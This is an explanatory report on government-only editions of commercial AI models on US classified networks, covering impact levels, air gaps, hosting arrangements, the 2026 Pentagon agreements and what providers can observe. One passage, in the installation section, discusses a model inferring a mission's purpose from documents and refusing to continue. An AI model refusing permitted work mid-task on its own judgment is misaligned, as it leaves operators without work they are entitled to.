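# Government-only editions of frontier AI models in classified clouds, and who can oversee them

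## Classified clouds and the terms used to describe them

Several American AI companies supply the US government with versions of their models that run on government networks, some of them classified. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes the model developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle. Anthropic is not on the list, although Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that it was the first AI company to deploy models on the Pentagon's classified systems.

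These arrangements raise the question of who outside the user's chain of command can still tell what a commercial AI model does once it moves onto a secret network. If an officer asks a model to sift intercepted messages, the officer's superiors can inspect the work. The company that made the model, the courts, Congress, inspectors general and the public are outside that chain, and they all need information that the network was built to keep in.

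In July 2026 Senator Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that the Pentagon had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of how it plans to use these tools or what testing and safeguards it has in place. Warren is a critic of the administration's military policy, but the announcement supports her on this point. It commits the Pentagon to "lawful operational use" and gives no contract terms. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that the announcement also omitted when the models would become available and what, if anything, the companies would earn.

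### Classification, clearances and need to know

The government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. An executive order defines each level by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Confidential matters little for AI because the government's classified clouds serve the two higher levels.

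Controlled unclassified information (CUI) ranks below the classified levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets security rules for the Pentagon's cloud suppliers, defines CUI in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) as information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard. Typical examples are personnel files and export-controlled technical data. People without a security clearance handle CUI every day.

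Agencies further restrict classified material about intelligence sources and methods, and about certain weapons programmes and operations, by putting it into compartments. Each compartment has its own list of approved readers, and people with a Top Secret clearance cannot read the material unless they are on that list.

A security clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a certain classification level. To see specific information at or below that level, the person must also have a "need to know", which means that whoever holds the information has decided that the person requires it for official work. An engineer at an AI company who holds a Top Secret clearance therefore may not read what officials type into the company's model unless someone in the agency decides that the engineer needs to see it.

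### Impact Levels

Classification applies to information. The Pentagon rates the cloud services that store and process that information on a separate scale, the Impact Level (IL). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the level based on both how sensitive the data are and how much harm a leak, tampering or loss of access would cause.

The four levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. Levels 1 and 3 are missing because the Pentagon merged them into their neighbours in 2015 and kept the old numbers, according to *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026), a page from Knox Systems, which sells help with government cloud approvals. Level 2 covers public and low-sensitivity data. The table gives DISA's descriptions of the other three levels and also covers the unofficial "IL7".

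| Level | What it may hold | Separation from other customers | How users connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL4 | CUI | Software separation on shared hardware is enough | Military users mostly through NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network; other customers may use the internet |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified data from national security systems | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government | As for IL4 |
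| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Dedicated infrastructure, in facilities approved for classified work | Private connections to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network, or other approved circuits |
| "IL7" | No definition in DISA's guide; officials use the term for networks above Secret | Not in the guide | Not in the guide |

The term "national security system" in the IL5 row is a legal category for federal computer systems used for intelligence, military command or classified work. Unclassified systems can also belong to it. DISA requires IL5 or higher for all national security system data.

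Press coverage most often blurs the boundary between IL5 and IL6. In 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, its department-wide AI platform. Both products were accredited for CUI at IL5, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026). Despite the military branding, that accreditation covers unclassified work. The Pentagon also uses commercial models on classified systems, but the suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between the two settings (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Evidence about GenAI.mil at IL5 is therefore weak evidence about a model on a Secret network, even if the model has the same name.

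An Impact Level covers only the hosting environment and the data that may enter it. As eWeek observed, the two IL5 approvals do not indicate which model is more accurate or better suited to a particular task.

### What officials mean by "IL7"

The Pentagon's announcement of May 2026 promised AI on both "IL6" and "IL7" networks but did not define IL7. DISA's guide of January 2025 does not include that level. It covers missions up to Secret. For anything higher, DISA refers agencies to other existing policies and notes that the intelligence community offers approved clouds above Secret. DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016) had the same upper limit. Knox Systems describes a December 2025 edition in which the scale still ends at IL6.

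Officials talk as if the scale continued to IL7. Federal News Network quoted Andrew Mapes, then the Pentagon's acting principal deputy chief digital and AI officer, as saying the department wanted to modernize GenAI.mil "not just at IL5, but IL6 and IL7". The outlet describes IL7 as the level for "highly restricted data". Breaking Defense calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", which is probably the most accurate short description.

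Cloud companies that sell at this level tend to use other terms. AWS cites accreditation under Intelligence Community Directive 503, a security directive from the Director of National Intelligence, on its page for the Top Secret cloud and mentions no Impact Level for that cloud. For its Secret cloud, AWS cites both the directive and IL6. Similarly, Palmer (2025), a vice president at Google's public sector business, announced an IL6 authorization for Google's isolated cloud and said it built on existing "IL5 and Top Secret" accreditation.

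This suggests that "IL7" is shorthand for Top Secret networks. It may also cover networks that carry compartmented intelligence, but the announcement does not make that clear. DISA's public guide explains what the Pentagon requires of suppliers at IL6, but the Pentagon has published no standard called IL7. When a company's AI is said to be approved for IL7, outsiders therefore cannot tell which rules applied.

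### Air gaps and restricted government regions

An air gap isolates a network from the internet and from less secure networks, so that data cross only by a controlled transfer. Journalists often shorten this to "shut off" from the internet, as in Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021). Technical definitions focus more on how data cross the gap. Josefowitz's *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (2022) quotes one standard version from a discussion among internet security specialists, which requires that two systems have no physical connection and that data move between them only manually. The specialists were considering adding the words "or wirelessly". The National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *logical perimeter* instead uses "air gap" for the point where an appropriate authority reliably reviews a system's output before it goes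 any further.

Under both definitions, a person must be involved in moving data across the gap. This matters for oversight because a log of what users asked a model, or a report that it made a dangerous mistake, leaves an air-gapped network only if someone inside has the authority to release it and chooses to do so.

Some companies use the term more broadly. TechTarget, a technology publisher, includes "logical" air gaps, in which encryption and access controls separate systems that share a network. That would not be enough at IL6. DISA describes an IL6 service as a "SECRET enclave", a closed and self-contained environment that includes the systems that manage the cloud as well as those that store and process data. The infrastructure has to be separate from everything else the operator runs, and DISA expects it to be an exact or close copy of the operator's commercial service. From here on,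 "classified enclave" means any separate computing environment of this kind that is approved to hold Secret or Top Secret information.

Although an IL6 cloud is isolated from the outside, it can serve many agencies at once over SIPRNet, and software separation between them is sufficient. A model inside may have thousands of users, none of whom are visible to the outside world.

A restricted government region differs from a classified one, though marketing material often puts the two side by side. AWS opened GovCloud in 2011 as infrastructure designed for US government security and compliance needs. According to the AWS public sector blog, the company opened its first air-gapped region for classified work, Top Secret-East, in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017. AWS advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud, with round-the-clock support from US citizens who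 hold security clearances.

A restricted region limits who may buy the service, where the data are stored and who may administer the machines, but it can stay connected to outside networks. DISA's rules for IL4 and IL5 include two requirements that make sense only if the service has an internet connection. Assessors look at whether an internet connection to the operator's network could become a back door into NIPRNet, and the service must keep working if the Pentagon cuts its internet access during a conflict. A model in a restricted region could therefore send usage records to its maker over a network connection, if the contract allowed it. If the model were in a classified enclave, a person would have to carry the records out or approve their transfer.

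### The four parties

The company that made a model is seldom the only company between it and the official who uses it. Four parties are usually involved:

- The provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains the model and supplies it.
- The cloud operator, such as AWS or Microsoft, runs the data centre and the cloud services that host the model.
- The integrator, such as Palantir, builds the model into the software that officials actually open.
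- The agency puts the model to work on its own data and accepts the security risk of doing so.

Claude's use in government shows how the model developer, cloud host and software supplier can be separate companies. Officials could get early Claude models through AWS's hosting, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. On classified networks, Claude worked as part of Maven, a military software toolkit from Palantir, so an analyst using Maven might have had no dealings with Anthropic.

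One company can fill two roles, as Google does by making the Gemini models and operating an air-gapped cloud. What a company can observe depends on which role it is filling. The Pentagon's announcement obscures the difference by calling all eight signatories "frontier artificial intelligence companies". But in televised remarks about the deals, quoted by Breaking Defense, Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's technology programmes, separated the "proprietary model companies" from "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS".

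DISA applies its security guide to every company involved in providing a cloud service, as when one company's software runs on a second company's cloud in a third company's data centre. The company that holds the contract with the Pentagon is responsible for the others' compliance. Whatever military users put into or create in the cloud belongs to the Pentagon unless the contract provides otherwise, and the operator may not mine it for purposes outside the contract. This presumably covers questions that officials type into a model. The operator owns its own logs on matters such as billing, capacity and malicious activity.

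### How a provider watches an ordinary customer

Outside government, the provider has much more control. A typical commercial customer sends requests over the internet to servers that the provider owns or rents. The provider knows which account sent each request and can stop serving that account at any time.

Monitoring then works in stages. Classifiers, smaller models trained to spot forbidden content, check requests and answers and can block an exchange immediately or flag it for review. The provider stores a log of the exchange, usually for a limited period. Staff or other automated tools examine what the classifiers flagged and look for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as many accounts working on parts of the same cyberattack. If they find a breach of the usage policy (the provider's written rules on what customers may do), the provider can warn the customer, restrict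 the account or ban it. The provider can also use what it learned to retrain its classifiers or change the model, and every customer gets the new version without installing anything.

Provider visibility, meaning what a provider can learn about how its model is used after delivery, is limited even here. Classifiers miss some misuse, and a banned user can come back under another name. Some business customers negotiate terms under which the provider stores no logs. Others reach the model through a separate cloud operator, so that operator may hold the records and the provider may see little of them.

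## The government editions and the networks each may run on

Whether a provider can see how officials use its model depends largely on which network the model runs on, and product names don't reliably show which network that is. In August 2026 the Pentagon opened an unclassified service called ChatGPT Mil to its staff. Ten days later a senior official, describing the move away from Claude on classified systems, told reporters that troops using Maven liked "the newer versions of ChatGPT". Both cases involved OpenAI's models, but the networks and the rules were different.

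### The product lines

Anthropic built Claude Gov for classified work from the start. Its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (6 June 2025) describes a set of models made only for national security agencies, with uses ranging from strategic planning to intelligence analysis and threat assessment. Only people who worked in classified environments could get access, and agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already running the models. "Highest level" could refer to Top Secret networks or just to the seniority of the agencies. Anthropic named no agency, cloud or Impact Level.

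In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and AWS said that Claude would run in Palantir's IL6 environment, hosted on AWS, which puts at least one Claude deployment at Secret. Claude is probably also used above Secret, given Anthropic's wording, but the company did not confirm this in terms that an outsider could check against a published standard.

OpenAI has used three names for its government editions. The first, ChatGPT Gov, launched in January 2025 and let agencies run OpenAI's chatbot in their own accounts on either the commercial or the restricted government version of Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI said this would help agencies meet security requirements such as IL5. The product had no blanket approval, so each agency still had to approve its own installation.

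OpenAI for Government followed in June 2025. It is a programme for bringing the company's products to government workers, not a piece of software, so it has no Impact Level. The programme includes ChatGPT Mil (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*), which the Pentagon launched on 31 August 2026 for unclassified work. ChatGPT Mil keeps users' data inside its own environment, and OpenAI does not train models on that data. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, the first release centred on chat, file handling, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, and the Pentagon expected people to use it mainly for documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration.

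Google launched Gemini for Government in August 2025 through the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. It runs on Google's cloud, and both civilian agencies and the Pentagon can buy it.

xAI announced Grok for Government on 14 July 2025. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* quoted the company as offering the suite to "federal, local, state, and national security customers", which is about as wide a market as an American government product can have. A city office and an intelligence agency could both be customers for Grok for Government, on networks with nothing in common. The Pentagon now lists the product under Starshield, SpaceX's government brand. The Pentagon's examples of its use are modest: market research for people who buy equipment, and supply-chain management for logisticians.

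### The July 2025 awards

xAI's launch coincided with a Pentagon announcement. On 14 July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, so the combined $800 million was an upper limit and gives no indication of what the companies have earned. CDAO (2025), as the office is known, said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning arrangements in which a model carries out a task of several steps with some independence. It did not say which networks the work would run on.

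The prototypes that the companies agreed to build under these awards became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Their intended uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Biddle drew on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The papers include one contract that reflects OpenAI's classified deployment, but The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. The government blacked out much of the text, so the link from prototype to classified tool depends heavily on Biddle's reading of what remains.

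Officials can also use models through products other than the branded editions. In the same announcement, CDAO listed several, including an Army workspace built by the company Ask Sage, the Pentagon's data analysis platform Advana, and Maven. These systems carry the integrator's or the department's name, though they run on the model underneath. Individual commands can also buy separately. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command*, reported a $3.5 million deal between OpenAI and the military's cyber operations command. A list of products with "Gov" or "Mil" in the name will therefore miss some of the government's use of these models, probably including some of the most sensitive use.

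### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff encounter commercial AI through GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform that opened on 9 December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first, its only model was Gemini for Government. According to Vincent, officials said then that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude, and ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later.

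All three models on the platform are approved at IL5, so pasting a Secret document into any of them would break the rules. But a person familiar with the work at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, much of it routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

Officials hope to extend GenAI.mil to IL6 and "IL7". If they do, the platform's name will also stop indicating a level, and anyone reading that something happened "on GenAI.mil" will have to find out which network was involved.

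### What the user numbers count

The Pentagon often cites GenAI.mil's growth as a success. The published figures are these:

| When | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | People using the platform around its launch |
| 1 May 2026 | Over 1.3 million | Personnel who "have used" it in its first five months |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | Daily users, according to The Next Web; probably everyone who had used it so far |
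| 31 August 2026 | 1.7 million | "Users", with no period given |

The June figure of 1.5 million probably counts everyone who had used GenAI.mil at least once, rather than daily users. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the figure at a think tank event. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported it for The Next Web as a count of daily users, which would mean that nearly half of the department opened the platform every day. Six weeks earlier, the War Department had announced that 1.3 million people had used the platform at some point and had entered "tens of millions" of prompts in total. Even 90 million prompts would come to about 70 per person over five months, or less than one per working day, though this average understates how often established users used the platform because many people joined late. The June figure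 also falls between the cumulative 1.3 million of May and the 1.7 million of August, which suggests that all three were counted the same way.

Constantin also attributed part of the growth to the arrival of Gemini, although Gemini was there on the first day. Clearer instructions to staff are a better explanation. In a December memo, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and make AI part of their work "immediately". On launch day a pop-up had appeared on Pentagon computers saying "I want YOU to use AI", and people in at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had put it there. The total includes everyone who logged in because Hegseth told them to, so it measures reach but gives little idea of how much work the models do.

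Accounts from users support this. The Pentagon reported that by May staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" (programs that use a model to carry out tasks), but in September an official with access told Vincent, "I can't build agents" on the platform, and said it had no API, which would let other software call a model. The same person paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. Another official required staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before presenting it. Access to features may differ between offices, and these accounts come from two people out of more than a million.

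The share of the workforce is also uncertain, because reporters use different totals. The figure of 1.7 million is 57 per cent of the three million that Quiroz-Gutierrez gave, but 49 per cent of Constantin's 3.5 million.

No figure in the table covers a classified network. GenAI.mil's totals don't count any analysts who use a model on the Secret network SIPRNet, or any prompts they enter there.

### The classified agreements of 2026

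Claude was almost the only AI tool used in classified settings until early 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* described it as the only one permitted there before the recent deals. In September, Michael similarly called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model".

Three agreements with rival developers changed this within about ten weeks:

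- xAI agreed on 23 February 2026 to let the military use Grok in classified systems, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.
- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement late on 27 February, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported. The news came within hours of President Trump's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology.
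- Google reached its agreement in April, after more than 600 of its employees had signed a letter urging the chief executive to refuse classified work.

OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it had not sought a classified contract earlier because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". Its agreement limits both how and where the models may run. ExecutiveGov reported that the deployment is cloud-only, which rules out edge devices, meaning hardware that runs a model on the spot, such as a computer aboard a drone. This matters for oversight because the models stay in data centres, where a cloud operator keeps the machines and some of the logs.

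The announcement of 1 May 2026 covered these three developers and five other companies, and committed all eight to both IL6 and "IL7". Early reports gave lower counts, partly because the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours after its first statement. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details, so the announcement did not mean that all eight companies' AI was already running on Secret and higher networks. At least one agreement, Reflection's, concerned a future product. The company had not publicly released any AI model by July, as Warren pointed out when she asked the Pentagon why it had chosen Reflection.

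The Pentagon also left the product names out of its statement. It promised "capabilities" from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX but did not mention Gemini for Government or Grok for Government. The classified versions may be the same models that GenAI.mil uses, older ones, or specially trained ones.

### How far the Pentagon has replaced Claude

The newcomers were there partly to replace Claude. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic insisted on limits to military use, Trump ordered "every agency in the United States Government" to stop using its technology. The order covered civilian departments and intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that it allowed a six-month phase-out.

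Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products then used in military operations in Iran. Some parts of the military acted sooner. A Marine Corps colonel told Janes on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude within Maven.

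In the fullest public account, reported by Vincent, Michael told reporters on 10 September 2026 that "about 90%" of the work on the military's classified systems had moved to other models. He said everything involving Maven or Palantir had moved months before, and the rest would move by the end of September. He also said troops using Maven had found the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, and Grok much faster than either.

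Michael was a party to the dispute, and the department was defending its treatment of Anthropic in court, so he had reason to describe the change as quick and painless. His 90 per cent was a rough spoken estimate, and he did not define it. It could refer to systems, contracts, users or volume of work, and the remaining tenth could be trivial or include the uses that are hardest to replace. His statement about Maven is more specific and more useful, since Maven was the best-known place where officials used Claude on classified networks. There the Pentagon changed the model provider but kept Palantir as the integrator.

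His end-of-September date was a target, which does not show that the Pentagon met it. The 90 per cent should not be taken as the figure for December.

Michael's estimate also does not cover intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Poulson reported that Anthropic had worked with the CIA since at least late 2023, well before Claude Gov was named. Trump's order applied to the CIA too, but its progress in replacing Claude could be quite different from the Pentagon's.

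The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is a harder case because it is an intelligence agency within the Pentagon. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban. Mythos has strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic had not yet released it to the public. If the reports were right, the NSA was adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest of the department was removing the old ones. It is unknown whether Michael counted the NSA in his 90 per cent.

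### Products, clouds and levels

The table lists the six product names first, then the agreements for classified networks. "Not announced" means that the provider's launch statement or the Pentagon's statement of 1 May 2026 did not include that detail.

| Product or agreement | Provider | Cloud | Highest level publicly confirmed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Anthropic | Not announced; AWS hosted earlier Claude models | Classified, exact level not announced; IL6 for Claude in Palantir's environment | 6 June 2025 |
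| ChatGPT Gov | OpenAI | The agency's own Microsoft Azure account | Unclassified; OpenAI aimed it at requirements such as IL5 | January 2025 |
| OpenAI for Government | OpenAI | Does not apply (a programme) | Does not apply | June 2025 |
| ChatGPT Mil | OpenAI | The Pentagon's GenAI.mil environment | IL5, unclassified | 31 August 2026 |
| Gemini for Government | Google | Google Cloud | IL5 on GenAI.mil, unclassified | August 2025; on GenAI.mil from December 2025 |
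| Grok for Government | xAI, now part of SpaceX | The Pentagon's GenAI.mil environment | IL5 on GenAI.mil, unclassified | 14 July 2025; on GenAI.mil from 31 August 2026 |
| Grok on classified systems | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Not announced | Agreement for IL6 and "IL7"; start dates not announced | 23 February 2026 |
| OpenAI models on classified networks | OpenAI | Cloud-only; operator not announced | Agreement for IL6 and "IL7"; start dates not announced | 27 February 2026 |
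| Google models on classified networks | Google | Not announced | Agreement for IL6 and "IL7"; start dates not announced | April 2026 |
| Other capabilities for classified networks | NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle | Not announced | Agreement for IL6 and "IL7"; products and start dates not announced | 1 May 2026 |

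## How a model is installed and run inside an isolated cloud

An agreement to put a model on a classified network takes effect only when a complete copy of the model is running on that network. A provider can change the model on its own internet servers overnight, but a classified enclave cannot reach those servers, so someone must bring the files in. A cloud operator must load them onto its machines, an official must accept the security risk, and an integrator usually must connect the model to the agency's data.

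### Preparing the files and crossing the air gap

The provider first picks one finished version of the model and freezes its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model. The weights come with software that loads them onto suitable chips and calculates answers.

Officials' questions do not change the installed copy's weights, which stay fixed unless somebody deliberately trains the model further. Emil Michael seemed to think otherwise in February 2026, when he worried that during a mission "the model itself learns what you're trying to do… and it stops working", a remark quoted in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. A fixed model cannot carry that knowledge from one mission to the next. But it can infer a task's purpose from the documents in a single conversation and refuse to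 continue, so his concern is partly valid.

Google gives the most detailed public account of how software is moved into an isolated cloud. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the customer downloads the software on a machine with internet access, copies it to a portable device such as an external hard drive or thumb drive, and takes it to the isolated site. Even a large model can be carried this way, since a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

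Staff at the isolated site then calculate a checksum, a short code derived from the entire contents of the files, and compare it with the checksum of the original. A match shows that the files arrived intact, but it cannot reveal a flaw that was already in the original, because an exact copy of flawed files would match too.

Google wrote these instructions for every customer of the product, including private companies. US agencies may add steps, such as scanning for malicious code or using a device that passes files in only one direction. AWS and Microsoft announce a model once it is available in their isolated clouds, but do not describe how they transfer it there.

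### The hosts, their staff and the weights

AWS offers models from several makers through a service called Bedrock, which lets customers send requests to the models without managing any machines. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps one "model deployment account" for each provider in each region. After the provider delivers a model, AWS copies the provider's software into that account, which AWS owns and operates and the provider cannot enter. This describes Bedrock in general, but AWS's classified regions run the same service, so the arrangement there is probably the same or stricter.

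Bedrock reached the Top Secret cloud in January 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The announcement confirms that a Claude model was available there, which Anthropic's own statements had left unclear. A person familiar with Claude Gov later told Nextgov/FCW that it could run there too. AWS added a second Secret region, Secret-West, in October 2025 (AWS, 2025). A month later, Bedrock opened in the older region, Secret-East, with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 and two Amazon models (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock is now available*, 2025).

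Claude had been in Palantir's Secret environment for about a year by then. That earlier deployment must have used another route, probably with Palantir running the model on machines it rented from AWS. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes Palantir as a partner that hosts Claude inside secure military networks. In that arrangement, Palantir may have controlled the working copy of the weights.

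Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service. The service gained approval for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud in early 2025 and DISA's approval for IL6 that February, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025). Palantir was among the first customers in both clouds. OpenAI stayed out of classified contracts for another year, but its models were still available in classified clouds because Microsoft sold them.

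Microsoft's announcements also complicate the common description of Claude as the only model on classified networks. Scientific American wrote that, until recently, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be operating there, while Defense One counted two large generative models, of which only Claude was at the frontier. A likely explanation is that a cloud operator can offer a model for months before many agencies adopt it. Approval records show what officials could have used, which may be much more than what they used.

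Unlike the other two isolated clouds, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped can sit in the customer's own building. Google surveys the site, and a hardware partner ships the racks. The customer can then choose Google, a trusted partner or both to run the system, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. If a partner runs it, that partner's staff work on machines that contain Gemini's weights.

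Google's technical answer to this problem is "confidential computing", in which the chip keeps data encrypted everywhere except in a protected area while processing them. Buck writes in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that with NVIDIA's newer chips, even the infrastructure's operators cannot see or alter the prompts customers send to Gemini. Buck works for NVIDIA, which sells the chips, and he was describing a preview of the product in April 2026. It is not public whether any US classified installation uses the feature.

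The table compares the hosts. Its entry on who staffs Microsoft's Top Secret cloud relies on a reseller's comparison, Carahsoft's *Technical Comparison & Benefits*, because no Microsoft document confirms this.

| Host | Sites | Who runs it | Who holds the working copy of the weights | Models confirmed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Secret | Two regions | AWS; IL6 rules add US citizenship restrictions for staff with access to data | AWS, in accounts closed to the provider | Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 |
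| AWS Top Secret | Two regions | AWS, with round-the-clock support from cleared US citizens | AWS, in accounts closed to the provider | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Azure Government Secret | Three regions, over 500 miles apart | Cleared US citizens | Presumably Microsoft, which runs the service | GPT-5.2 |
| Azure Government Top Secret | Undisclosed places in the continental US | Only cleared US citizens, according to Carahsoft | Presumably Microsoft, which runs the service | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 |
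| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | The customer's premises or another data centre | Google, a partner or both | Whoever operates the racks | Gemini Pro and Flash |

In every case, the agency sends requests to a service and receives answers. It does not normally get the weights as a file it could take elsewhere. The provider keeps the original weights, but someone else holds the copy that officials use.

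Some users work outside government. In June 2026 Amazon opened its Secret-East region to private defence contractors and research institutions for their own classified work, including work with generative AI. Northrop Grumman was the first of them to use it.

### What the security approval examines

A system on a government network needs an authorization to operate, which is an official's signed acceptance of the security risk of running it. For Pentagon clouds, DISA first examines the cloud service and issues a provisional authorization. An agency that wants to use the service can then rely on DISA's work and assess only what it adds, such as the integrator's application and its own data connections. Intelligence agencies use a parallel process under Intelligence Community Directive 503.

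Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* sets out what DISA looks for. The starting point is the strictest baseline of FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for checking cloud security. DISA adds the Pentagon's own requirements and a further set for classified systems. Assessors then check matters such as these:

- whether the service encrypts data in storage and in transit, and who holds the keys
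- who can log in, with what rights, and whether the system records their actions
- how quickly the operator patches known weaknesses
- whether the machines meet the IL6 rules on separation and location
- whether the operator's staff meet the citizenship rules

The process grades a system on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity here means protection against unauthorized changes to data, so a system can meet this standard while storing a troop movement that an AI model invented. Microsoft advertises that its Secret cloud has a "high" rating for both confidentiality and integrity, above the moderate level that IL6 requires, but neither rating measures whether GPT-5.2 summarizes a document correctly.

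The model is only a small part of this kind of review, as Google's list of approved services shows. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which Google last reviewed in April 2026, lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash alongside firewalls, storage and load balancers as components that DISA's IL6 authorization covers. The list gives no version numbers, although two versions of Gemini can behave very differently.

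Contracts, law and policy limit what officials may use the model for. The authorization does not, so an agency could use the same approved installation to draft travel guidance or to choose targets without changing any security controls.

The government tests models separately from approving the clouds they run on, and much less is public about the model tests. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes "rigorous and multilayered testing, evaluation, and approval" of every model before deployment. Anthropic was arguing that it posed no hidden danger to military systems, so it had reason to stress how thorough the government's checks were.

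The company needs approval too. According to the same brief, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting Top Secret clearances to its facilities and staff. Anthropic lists cloud approvals for Claude only up to IL5. In classified clouds, Claude presumably runs under AWS's and Palantir's approvals.

### Connecting the model to data

A newly installed model contains no information from last night's intelligence reports. The integrator's main job is to supply them, usually by retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, the integrator's software searches the agency's databases, selects passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt with the question. The model then answers from those passages. Its weights do not change, and it does not retain the passages after the exchange ends.

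Most of the effort goes into this layer. Bedrock launched in the Top Secret cloud without AWS's ready-made retrieval and agent tools, which AWS planned to add later. Early customers had to build their own or buy them from a company such as Palantir.

The integrator also decides what the model can do besides write. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American in March 2026 that Claude sat "on top" of existing military software and worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It had no connection to "effectors", systems such as weapons that act in the physical world. An integrator could add such a connection without changing the model's weights, and the model's maker would have no direct way to notice.

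### One request from keyboard to log

Suppose an analyst working on an intelligence agency's Top Secret network wants a summary of messages the agency intercepted overnight from a foreign military unit. The agency uses an integrator's application with a Claude model on AWS. This invented example assumes that the classified service works as AWS's general documentation describes.

1. The analyst types her request into the application. She can read it, and so can agency security staff who monitor activity on the network.
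2. The application checks which compartments she may enter, finds the intercepted messages and copies them into the prompt. The agency's administrators for the application may be able to read the prompt. The integrator's engineers can read it only if they are cleared for the material and the agency gives them access.
3. The prompt travels to Bedrock over a private, encrypted connection. Network staff can see that something passed, and when, but cannot read it.
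4. Bedrock decrypts the prompt and the model processes it on AWS's chips. Nobody needs to read it at this stage. AWS runs automated checks for abuse on its ordinary service, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* rules out human access to the text during those checks.
5. The summary appears on the analyst's screen. If she saves it to a shared folder, colleagues with access to the same compartments can read it as well.
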